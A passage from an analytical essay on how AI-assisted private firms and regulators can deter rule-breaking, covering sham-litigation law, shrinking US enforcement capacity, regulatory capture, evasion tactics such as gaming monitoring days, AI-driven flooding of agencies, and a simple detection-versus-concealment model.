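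American courts are reluctant to punish people for suing, since everyone has a right to ask the government, including its courts, for help. A lawsuit can therefore violate antitrust law only if it is a sham. The Supreme Court set the test for a sham in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Columbia and other film studios had sued a hotel operator for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The studios lost, and the operator argued that the suit was an unlawful attempt to stifle competition.

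The Court said that a judge must first ask whether the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. The judge considers the plaintiff's motive only if the suit was baseless, and then asks whether the plaintiff was trying to harm a competitor through the burden of the legal process instead of through its outcome. The studios had a reasonable argument on an unsettled point of copyright law, so their suit was not a sham, whatever their motive for suing the hotel.

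This test catches few abusive suits. A firm with a 15% chance of winning might pass it while suing mainly to drain its competitor's resources. Courts have been stricter about campaigns of litigation. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against trucking companies that had allegedly opposed their competitors' successive licence applications regardless of merit. That precedent matters more now that AI can draft hundreds of complaints at little cost. Under the False Claims Act, if a relator sues without the government and the court finds the claim clearly frivolous or meant mainly to harass, it can make the relator pay the defendant's legal costs.

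A constrained actor needs a higher standard than staying out of trouble. The Court's distinction between process and outcome suggests asking whether the suit would still be worth bringing if defending it cost the rival nothing. Suppose the lawful manufacturer has a 60% chance of proving the false customs declarations as a relator, expects an $800,000 award if it wins, and must spend $300,000 on the suit. After costs, it gains an average of $180,000 from the award alone, and more if the rival starts paying duty, so it has no need to wear the rival down. If its chance of winning were 5%, the expected award would be $40,000, and it would have to justify spending the other $260,000. The chance to end a large and continuing fraud might justify that spending, but the legal bills imposed on the rival would not.

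How the manufacturer handles the case also helps show its motive. A plaintiff who wants the rival to obey the law checks for innocent explanations before suing, asks only for documents that bear on the violation, and settles once the rival pays what it owes and stops cheating. A plaintiff using the case as a pretext tends to announce the accusation to the rival's customers before testing it, and to find a new complaint whenever the old one fails. Island's suit looks sound because it concerned a particular customs duty, the Commerce Department agreed that Sigma owed it, and Sigma's own catalogue contradicted its customs forms.

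## Helping regulators act

The lawful manufacturer depends mostly on a regulator to act on the acid in the river, because the bounties and damages described so far reward other kinds of case. Regulators often know about a violation and do nothing. At the end of January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database listed almost 700 plants with high-priority violations of air pollution law, some going back nearly three years. It also listed more than 3,000 facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, with violations at least three years old. *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*, a press release from the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, reports that only 12% of the air polluters and 2% of the water polluters had faced any enforcement action in the past year.

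The agency already had these names, so better detection alone would not have helped. An agency may have too few people to pursue a case, or evidence that would not stand up in court. It may lack the power to require a response, as with the methane alerts that most recipients ignored, or its leaders may not want to bring the case.

Suppose an agency has 40,000 staff hours a year, each case takes 400 hours, and there are 2,000 cheats. The agency can complete 100 cases, so it punishes 5% of the cheats. If finding the violation takes 50 of the 400 hours and AI does all of that work, the agency can complete 114 cases and punish 5.7%. If AI also helps with the evidence and legal drafting, reducing each case to 160 hours, the agency can complete 250 cases and punish 12.5%. The rival facing a $10 million penalty broke even at 10%, so it would keep cheating if AI only helped find violations, but would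 be deterred if AI helped with the whole case.

### Staff, money and cases in the United States

An agency's capacity can shrink quickly. The table compares three federal agencies in the fiscal years that ended in September 2024 and September 2025.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax audit and collection staff at year end | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from tax audits | about $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
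| EPA inspections | 8,611 | 8,296 |
| EPA civil cases concluded | 1,851 | 2,127 |
| EPA civil cases concluded in court | 60 | 49 |
| Securities enforcement actions | about 580 | 456 |

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost the most. By January 2026 its audit and collection staff had fallen to 17,517, 36% below the 2024 figure, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. (TIGTA is the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.) The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025.

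The IRS also lost much of its extra funding. Congress had voted it about $79.4 billion in 2022, but TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) shows that Congress later cut this to about $26 billion and took $41.8 billion of the reduction from enforcement. The remaining extra money for enforcement ran out at the end of 2025.

Total enforcement revenue fell much less than audit revenue, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, because most of it comes from unpaid balances and the IRS had restarted its automated collection notices. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue then rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But notices mostly reach people whose debts the IRS already knows about, and finding hidden income takes an audit.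 Audits also take years to bring in money, so the revenue lost by doing fewer of them will probably show up late.

The EPA concluded more civil cases in fiscal 2025 than in any of the previous eight years, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project replies that two requirements, on industrial risk-management plans and drinking-water standards, accounted for nearly 40% of the administrative cases settled under the new administration. The Justice Department filed only 16 suits against polluters on the EPA's behalf in the year after the January 2025 inauguration, 76% fewer than in the first year of the previous administration.

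New lawsuits are a better guide to current enforcement effort than concluded ones, which may have started long before. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under President Obama, calculated that the Biden administration was responsible for 93% of the year's civil penalties and court or agency orders to fix violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. One case, against Hino Motors, made up 69% of the penalties. Hino had falsified emissions data from 2010 to 2019, and more than 105,000 of its illegal engines ended up in American trucks. The EPA said this gave Hino an unfair advantage over law-abiding American companies, which had waited up to 15 years for the sentence.

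The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 than in any year for at least two decades, according to the lawyers Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. It won orders for a record $17.9 billion, but $14.9 billion of that came from a single old Ponzi scheme. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing an action, though nobody outside the agency knows how many of those involved a violation. Wealth Professional's *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* reports that the SEC started five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the six months after fiscal 2025.

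The SEC has answered that the number of actions is a poor measure of enforcement and that it now concentrates on fraud that directly harms investors (Covington, *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, 2026). That focus is reasonable for an agency with limited staff, but a company deciding whether to risk a violation is likely to notice how seldom the SEC charges similar companies.

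### What regulators want from detection tools

In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) asked nine practitioners in the European Union whether AI would suit agencies this short of staff. Most worked for consumer-protection or data-protection authorities, and all had experience of detecting deceptive design. Deceptive design misleads users of websites and apps or pushes them into choices that benefit the business, for example through a false low-stock warning or a subscription that is hard to cancel.

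Rossi and Parkin identified seven stages of enforcement from the interviews. An authority advises businesses on the law, sweeps large numbers of websites, screens the results for likely violations, gathers information that is not public, establishes whether somebody broke the law, takes action, and later checks that the business has changed its site and not changed it back. Few authorities do all seven. The detection tools that academics build help mainly with sweeping and screening. They do little about the bottleneck at a later stage. One consumer-protection official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

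Much of the trouble is that the tools detect deceptive designs rather than breaches of the law. Researchers have catalogued these designs and trained software to recognise them, but no law bans a design merely because it is in a catalogue. An official needs to know which article of which law a screen violates. Only a few tools identify this, and they deal with cookie banners, where the rules are unusually clear because the EU's top court has ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

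Software also can't collect all the evidence it would need. It can record that a shop displays "only 2 left" on a thousand pages, but the authority has to demand the shop's stock records to find out whether the claim is false. Someone may have to read a countdown timer's code to learn whether it restarts at zero.

The practitioners also wanted records that would survive a challenge in court. They needed to know when the software captured each screen and how it reached its result, and to be able to repeat the process. Most of the academic tools do not time-stamp what they collect. Those built on large language models use proprietary systems, which makes it harder for an authority to keep an investigation confidential or explain a finding to a judge. A data-protection official found it hard to take the models' output at face value, while a consumer-protection official said one model had found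 more possible violations than the staff had, and that many were worth pursuing. None of the nine practitioners thought legal proceedings could rely on automated tools alone.

Some authorities must also justify why they picked one business over another. One official worried that authorities might end up pursuing whichever violations were easiest to write software for. This concern is stronger for a tool donated by a competitor, since it may have been built to target the donor's rivals.

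The interviews covered nine people recruited through personal contacts and referrals, who can't represent every regulator. They also took place in early 2025, when language models were considerably weaker. Better models will make fewer mistakes and may be able to match a screen to a statute, but someone with the legal power to demand a company's stock records will still have to obtain them before a model can examine them.

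### What an outsider can supply

A constrained actor can shorten the later stages by preparing an evidence file organised around the legal requirements. In the acid example, the lawful manufacturer would begin with the discharge limit in the rival's permit, then give the time and place of each reading, the sensor's calibration record, readings from above and below the rival's pipe, and the name of everyone who handled a sample. An aligned AI can assemble the file, check each reference and look for innocent explanations. The file should state that the sender competes with the suspect, and end with a list of evidence only an inspector can get, such as samples from inside the plant. The manufacturer may never hear whether the file helped, because authorities keep their investigations confidential.

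It can also pay for open-source tools, which three of Rossi and Parkin's interviewees considered essential. An authority can change these tools, share them with its counterparts and avoid difficult public procurement procedures. Somebody has to maintain the tools, though, and outside money would help. One interviewee advised developers to approach an authority's data science unit and build something for a specific inquiry, which is more likely to be used than a general detector.

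Some authorities have no programmers, only lawyers who need somebody to tell them what is technically possible. A coalition of firms could lend them engineers, but this creates a conflict of interest if an engineer's employer competes with the firms under investigation. It would be safer for the engineers to build tools without choosing targets or reading case files, or for the coalition to fund a university to do the work.

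Regulators also need help before any violation occurs. Kolt notes that AI agents can already draft legislation. An aligned AI could read a proposed rule, look for loopholes and estimate what it would cost firms of different sizes, which might save an official weeks of work. But whoever drafts a rule can slip in an advantage for themselves, so the analysis is worth little unless others can see the data and repeat the calculation. Cheap analysis could also help consumer groups and small firms, which can seldom afford to answer a large company's experts.

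Supporting an agency's budget is the form of help least open to abuse, because extra inspectors can investigate any cheat and the donor cannot direct them at a particular competitor. Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* argues that penalties keep bad actors from gaining an advantage, and a lawful manufacturer could make the same argument to its legislators. For tax enforcement, the returns that Boning and colleagues estimated already make a strong financial case for funding. Natasha Sarin, a former Treasury adviser, calls defunding the IRS "a money-losing" proposition in Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Congress cut the money anyway, so another study may not change its mind, but voters and businesses that demand enforcement might.

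None of this helps much when an agency's leaders oppose a case. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, EPA staff now need prior approval for enforcement that might affect energy production. Even a perfect file on an oil refinery could go unread. The constrained actor would have to take it to a state regulator, a court or a newspaper, or keep it for a later administration.

### Foreign bribery and American competitors

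Governments can also steer enforcement towards particular offenders. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 forbids the companies it covers from bribing foreign officials for business. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the act unless the Attorney General approved, and to review existing ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Focuses FCPA Enforcement With New Guidelines* (2025). *DOJ Announces New Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement Guidelines* (Anders, Savarese and Flodr, 2025) reports that the order's title gave the reason as furthering "American Economic and National Security".

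The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under new guidelines, after closing nearly half of the foreign-bribery investigations that the previous administration opened, according to Mondaq. Jarvis (2025), in *Feds Reboot FCPA Agenda With Narrower Enforcement Focus*, writes that cases would centre on American competitiveness, national security and transnational cartels. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New DOJ FCPA guidance focused on vindicating US interests abroad* lists fair opportunities for American companies among the main factors. Prosecutors ask, among other things, whether the bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete.

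The statute did not change, but the probability of punishment, p, now depends partly on who lost the contract. Suppose an American engineering firm bribes an official to win a contract to build a port. If the honest runner-up is from Ohio, prosecutors have an American victim. If the runner-up is Danish, they don't, although the bribe and the harm to the people who will use the port are the same. If p falls from 12% to 4% in the Danish case, the expected cost of a $10 million fine falls from $1.2 million to $400,000, and a bribe worth $1 million becomes profitable again.

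Honest American exporters may well gain from this, because bribery by foreign competitors is a real problem for them and their evidence of a lost contract now carries more weight. The guidelines do not exempt American bribers, especially those that cheat other American firms. But an honest Danish firm is constrained just as an honest firm in Ohio is, and it has lost some of its protection. Other governments could do the same and go after American companies first. Each country would then punish mainly the bribes that hurt its own firms, and a bribe would go unpunished if no losing bidder came from a country that prosecutes. Mondaq also points out that the next administration may change the priorities significantly, so anyone who pays bribes now is taking a risk.

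### AI developers that ask for rules

A firm can also ask for new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, have backed the California bills SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. In Illinois, SB 315 deals with independent audits of AI developers.

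Critics suspect such companies of seeking regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the industry, or one firm in it, at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. He was attacking Anthropic's support for state regulation in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

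Both men could be partly right. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) points out that the same regulation can make consumers better off and enrich a group of producers. Suppose a new rule makes every metal-parts plant install an acid monitor that costs $500,000 a year. A large firm that makes a million parts a year would pay 50 cents a part. A newcomer planning to make 50,000 would pay $10 a part, far more than the $2 it could hope to earn on each, so it never opens. The river gets cleaner, and the large firm avoids a competitor that would have pushed prices down.

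Salop and colleagues explain why newcomers make a tempting target. They treat lobbying as a kind of auction, in which firms that would lose from a rule spend money to stop it. A firm that has built a factory has a lot to lose, so it will spend more than a newcomer that has built nothing and can invest elsewhere. Yet the newcomer's output would have lowered the price just as much. Consumers may lose more than the producers gain, but they are often too scattered to organise.

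Amodei's reply therefore answers an important part of the charge, since an exemption for small companies spares the competitors that are easiest to exclude. The exemption doesn't rule out an advantage over other large developers, or over a start-up about to outgrow it.

### Telling the two motives apart

A sensible first step is to check whether the firm could profit from the rule at all. Salop and colleagues argue that if a regulation is not a plausible way to raise rivals' costs and increase profits, one can rule out the self-interested explanation. A firm whose costs would rise by more than its prices would not profit from the rule. It might still have other selfish reasons to support it, such as a better reputation or the hope of avoiding a stricter rule.

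If the firm could profit from the rule, its support doesn't show its motive, and its reaction to amendments is more informative. The legislature could offer to pay for monitors at small plants, which would protect the river equally well and let the newcomer open. A firm that cares about the river would have little reason to object, but one that wants fewer competitors would have a strong one. For AI audits, the equivalent would be a public fund for smaller developers or a fee that rises with revenue. A $5 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but costs a company with $50 million 10%.

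Another kind of amendment makes the rule harder on its backers. A developer that wants truthful audits should accept having auditors randomly assigned and centrally paid, as in Gujarat, even though it could no longer choose its own. Legislators could also test a developer's support by asking whether it would back the same bill without protection from lawsuits. If a certificate brings that protection, the developer has a reason to support certification even if the checks are weak.

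A firm can also pass all these tests while the bill is under debate and then lobby to cut the regulator's funding. Its conduct after the debate therefore counts for more, including whether it supports the agency's budget and hands over its records when it is itself under investigation.

A rule can be good even if a selfish company supports it, and legislators can judge it by its likely effects. The company's motive matters more when legislators must rely on its evidence about the danger or the cost. An honest company can make its claims easier to check by publishing its estimate of what it and its competitors would gain or lose, and the least restrictive version of the rule it would accept.

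## How rule-breakers respond

A real firm would adapt as regulators and competitors got better at catching it, unlike the rival manufacturer in the examples so far, which keeps cheating in the same way. It could break a different rule that nobody checks, follow the rules only on inspection days, move abroad, fight back, or keep the agency too busy to reach its case. Most of these responses cost money, so even a rival that avoids punishment may lose part of what it gains by cheating.

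### Cheating where nobody checks

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 firms and asked them to correct old tax returns. The firms had reported less revenue than the authority had estimated from sources such as customers' purchase reports and credit card data. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how the firms responded. The tax years were already over, so the firms could change what they reported but not how they had done business.

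Only 10–20% of the firms sent notices filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms just didn't comply, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

When the notice stated the authority's estimate, firms that corrected their revenue added 93 cents for each missing dollar, and 36% of those filing a correction matched the estimate exactly. The estimate was a lower bound, so these firms had probably admitted only what the authority already knew. When the notice omitted the estimate, firms added only 36 cents per missing dollar.

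However, for each dollar of revenue they added, firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs. A firm that admitted to another $100,000 of sales would therefore report only $4,000 more in taxable profit. Some of these costs could have been real, since a firm that forgets to report a sale may also forget to report what it spent on it. Carrillo and colleagues doubted that this explained much. More than half of the notices concerned gaps above $50,000, 28% of the firms had originally reported no revenue, and firms most often listed the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

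Importers can respond in the same way. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Yang, which found that when customs officers in the Philippines cracked down on one way of avoiding duty, importers switched to another. If officers check only the price of the rival's alloy, the rival may start to misdescribe the metal. An agency does better to check everything that determines the amount owed. AI makes this cheaper where others hold records that can be compared with the firm's, but nobody outside the firm reports all its costs, so checking the rest still requires an ordinary audit.

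### Behaving well on inspection days

A polluter that knows which days the air will be measured can cut its emissions on those days. For years, about 600 American monitoring sites measured airborne particles only once every six days, on dates the EPA published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been good. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or after a site stopped monitoring. He concluded that polluters cut back on the one day in six that was monitored, and didn't shift that pollution to the other days.

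Local governments also want good readings, because the EPA judges whole counties and one that fails the standard can lose highway funding. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. Issuing those warnings may be legal, and so may running a factory at half capacity on those days, but both give the EPA misleading readings.

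The EPA's inspector general later looked for the same pattern in a wider set of sites in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days off at sites that measured every third day, and about 4% higher when monitors that should run daily were offline. Among the sites with worse air on days off, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if those days had counted. The inspector general stressed that these averages do not prove malice at any particular site.

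Gaps in the data from sites that sample daily may mean that someone switches the monitors off when the air is bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou tested for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* by checking whether monitors went offline on days when the local government had forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

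Timing is easier to counter than most forms of evasion. By the EPA's 1993 figures, measuring every day would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, or some $12 million more for all 600 sites. Keeping the dates secret costs less, and the EPA has agreed to restrict who receives the calendar. The EPA can also stop polluters from benefiting from missing data. In the federal Acid Rain Program, according to Resources, if a power plant supplies too little data, the EPA fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent reading, so the plant gains nothing by losing a bad day's figures.

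### Moving to a laxer jurisdiction

If the rival can no longer avoid treating its acid at home, it could move its plant to a country that allows dumping. Suppose shipping the parts back costs $2 each. The rival would still save $4 of the $6 per part that treatment costs, or $500,000 a year on 125,000 parts, and would recover a $2 million moving bill in four years. The lawful manufacturer would again face a cheaper competitor but would have no violation to report, and the acid would affect people along a different river.

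Firms can also relocate within a country. In American counties that fail the air standard, a company that adds a factory must use the cleanest available technology regardless of cost, which gives it a reason to build in a county that meets the standard. Zou cites several earlier studies in which incomplete regulation shifted pollution between regions or industries.

Relocation is less of a problem where the violation depends on a particular place. The people clearing forest in Brazil wanted that specific land, and the satellite alerts did not seem to push them into neighbouring areas. But a business that is mostly software could move far more cheaply than a factory.

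A rule that applies to the sale can solve this problem, but more detection at home cannot. If a country requires importers to show how their suppliers treat acid, the rival has the same obligation wherever it produces. The European Union's planned methane requirements for imported fuel work this way, though their delay shows how hard such rules are to introduce.

### Silencing witnesses and fighting back

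A rule-breaker can try to stop evidence from reaching an agency. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* reports that in fiscal 2024 the SEC brought a record 11 actions over attempts to impede people from contacting it. Seven public companies settled over agreements that made employees give up possible whistleblower awards. A rival's bookkeeper who signs such an agreement can still report false accounts, but she loses the money that might have made her willing to risk her job.

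Private enforcers are exposed to retaliation because they pay their own lawyers. In the earlier example, the lawful manufacturer expected to gain $180,000 on average by suing over the false customs declarations. If there is an even chance that the rival answers with a defamation suit that costs $400,000 to defend, that gain becomes an average loss of $20,000. The rival may never have to file its suit, since a credible threat would deter the manufacturer just as well.

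Public agencies are more likely to face political pressure. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The gas industry had also been fighting the agency in court since December 2024, Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. The companies were opposing a proposed rule rather than avoiding punishment for violations, but rule-breakers could use similar methods.

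Before Southern California's air board rejected proposed pollution rules, it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Proposals usually draw only a handful of comments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Only five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick's chief executive suggested they might have forgotten, and said the company had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign.

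Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were false. It is also unclear how much the emails mattered, because nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the fees. The consultant who ran the campaign said it made "a massive difference", but he has a commercial reason to think so.

In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents denied sending emails that were submitted in their names to oppose clean-air rules, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation of both campaigns. Use of a real person's name without consent is easier to prove than an email's influence,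 because the person can testify.

### Swamping the agency

An agency that has to read everything it receives can run out of time for its real cases. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge, caused by AI agents, in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. The paper collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions and attributes most of them to language models that produce text cheaply. The evidence that AI caused each surge is mostly the judgement of the public body or another credible observer, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

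Complaints to British local councils used to be about two pages long, and most are now around ten times that, a representative of council lawyers said in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for. It partly blames AI, along with the cost of living, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Mondaq's *AI Led Complaints In The Disciplinary Context* reports that complaints to the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales were 80% higher in late 2025 than a year earlier.

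Many of these people have a real grievance and could not have afforded a lawyer, and most are not trying to protect a violator. But a rule-breaker benefits from the delay no matter who causes it, and could deliberately add to it. A South African ombudsman receives AI-written complaints of 150 pages, some citing invented court cases, and said that the financial firms now use AI to write their replies too (The Citizen, *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*).

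Suppose the agency that could punish 12.5% of cheats with AI's help receives 20,000 extra filings that each take half an hour to read. Reading them takes 10,000 of its 40,000 staff hours. The remaining hours are enough for 187 cases instead of 250, so the share of cheats it punishes falls to just over 9%. That is below the rival's break-even point of 10%, so cheating is profitable again even though no evidence has been hidden.

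A few people can flood a tip line. The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, then a record, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Without those two, the total would have been about 11,000, slightly below the 2022 figure. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers now say AI is causing a surge of tips. The SEC's totals don't clearly support that claim. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and 26,000 in fiscal 2026, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

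Agencies can't simply ignore AI-written complaints. British guidance treats them like any other complaint, according to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*. Agencies can ask for shorter complaints, though, and TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that some organisations are considering word limits or fixed forms.

A fee also works. After the Financial Ombudsman began charging professional representatives to bring cases, they brought 4,300 between July and September 2025, down from about 37,100 a year earlier, and the remaining cases were more likely to succeed, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*. A pause in complaints about car loans also reduced the number of cases.

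Filing fees are a poor defence against deliberate obstruction. A firm protecting a $1 million gain would pay $50 to file a time-wasting request, while a worker with a true complaint might not. Refunding the fee when a complaint proves sound would help the worker. The lawful manufacturer can also help by keeping its own evidence file short, since that file is in the same queue.

### AI-assisted fraud and concealment

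Evidence that AI helps people break rules and hide it is thinner than the evidence on complaints. Corso (2026) reports in *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* that the SEC's head of enforcement is looking for frauds that use AI to deceive social media users. According to The Citizen, South Africa's financial conduct authority has issued several warnings about scammers who use AI to impersonate people and promote fake investments. Neither report measures how much fraud AI has added, and both concern deceiving the public, which is different from hiding a violation from an auditor.

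AI could make rule-breaking easier to hide. Keeping false records consistent takes time and often an accomplice who might talk. Software that writes plausible documents could do some of this work, but it cannot change a bank's payment record or a sensor reading downstream.

### A contest between detection and concealment

A simple model shows how concealment changes the earlier comparison of gain and expected sanction. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *D* be the enforcer's effort to detect violations and *H* the rival's effort to hide them. The chance of punishment is

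p = D / (D + H)

so equal efforts give 50%. Each unit of concealment costs the rival *h*, so a rival that cheats bears a total burden of pF + hH, the expected sanction plus what it spends on hiding.

The rival chooses the *H* that makes this burden smallest. More concealment lowers the expected fine, but by less each time, and the rival stops when another unit would save only as much as it costs. That happens when D + H = √(FD/h), as long as hD is less than *F*. Substituting this into the formulas gives

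p = √(hD/F)

total burden = 2√(hFD) − hD

The table gives the results for a penalty of 100.

| Detection, D | Cost of hiding, h | Concealment, H | Chance of punishment, p | Expected fine | Spent on hiding | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 20% | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 21 | 30% | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 36 | 10% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 64 | 20% | 20 | 16 | 36 |

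In the first row, a rival that cheats faces an expected fine of 20 and spends 16 on concealment, for a total of 36. This total deters a rival that would gain 30 by cheating, although the fine alone would not. A rival that would gain 45 still cheats and escapes punishment four times out of five, but it keeps only 9 on average. Enforcement can therefore remove most of the advantage of cheating while most violations go unpunished. An agency that counts only the fines would miss the spending on concealment, which is nearly half of the burden it imposes.

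Higher penalties work less well when the rival can hide. Raising the fine in the first row from 100 to 400 gives the rival more reason to hide, so *p* falls from 20% to 10% and the expected fine only doubles. The total burden rises from 36 to 76, or by less if the rival cannot pay 400.

In the third row, AI cuts the cost of hiding to a quarter and detection stays the same. The burden falls from 36 to 19, and the rival that would gain 30 starts cheating again. In the fourth row, the enforcer does four times as much detection and the burden returns to 36. If AI also cuts the cost of detection to a quarter, the enforcer spends no more than before. For a given penalty, the result depends only on *h* multiplied by *D*, so AI's effect depends on whether it lowers the cost of detection or concealment more.

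Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the rival knows how hard the enforcer is looking and that all concealment is equally useful. In Ecuador, adding costs that nobody could check took little more than typing a number, so *h* was close to zero, but hiding acid from sensors along a whole river would be very expensive. An enforcer can therefore raise *h* by choosing what to measure, even if it can't afford more detection.

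### Finding out which side AI helps more

The number of cases is a poor guide to whether enforcement is working. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 456 the year before. Better concealment or more honest companies could produce such a fall, though the SEC describes this one as deliberate. An agency could also bring more cases while catching a smaller share of cheats. Suppose it catches 246 of 2,000 cheats one year and 300 the next, but the number of cheats, estimated from random audits, has grown to 4,000. The chance of being caught has then fallen from 12.3% to 7.5%.

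Random audits give a better estimate, but they miss whatever the auditors can't see, so an industry that hides violations well would look honest. Independent measurements help detect this concealment. The EPA's inspector general recommended regularly comparing official air readings with data from other sources, and the EPA agreed. If the gap between them widens as AI spreads, concealment is probably increasing, though the agency would have to rule out changes in equipment and weather.

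An agency can also keep the records from this year's random audits and examine them again in five years with better software. Suppose the first audits find violations at 5% of firms. If the second examination raises the figure to 6%, hiding was not much of a problem, at least in those records. If it raises the figure to 15%, the first audits missed two-thirds of the firms with violations.

The costs on each side are harder to observe, but closed cases provide some evidence. Agencies know how many staff hours they spent proving each violation, and convicted firms' books may show what they paid for false paperwork and silence. If staff hours per violation fall faster than those payments over several years, AI is helping enforcers more than rule-breakers. But these firms were caught, so their books may not show how little successful concealment costs.

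## What a scrupulous enforcer may not do

The lawful manufacturer's scruples apply to enforcement as well as to dumping acid. They rule out fining every firm that the software flags, breaking into the rival's computers to find the real invoices, and watching every workshop in the country. A scrupulous enforcer will therefore lose some cases that a less careful one would win.

### Three systems that accused innocent people

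Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had claimed too much in welfare benefits. Officials had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years, but they had treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Robodebt removed staff from this process. It was meant to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The lawyers' magazine LSJ reports that the government planned to use the method on more than 850,000 cases, which would have taken over 40 years at the old pace.

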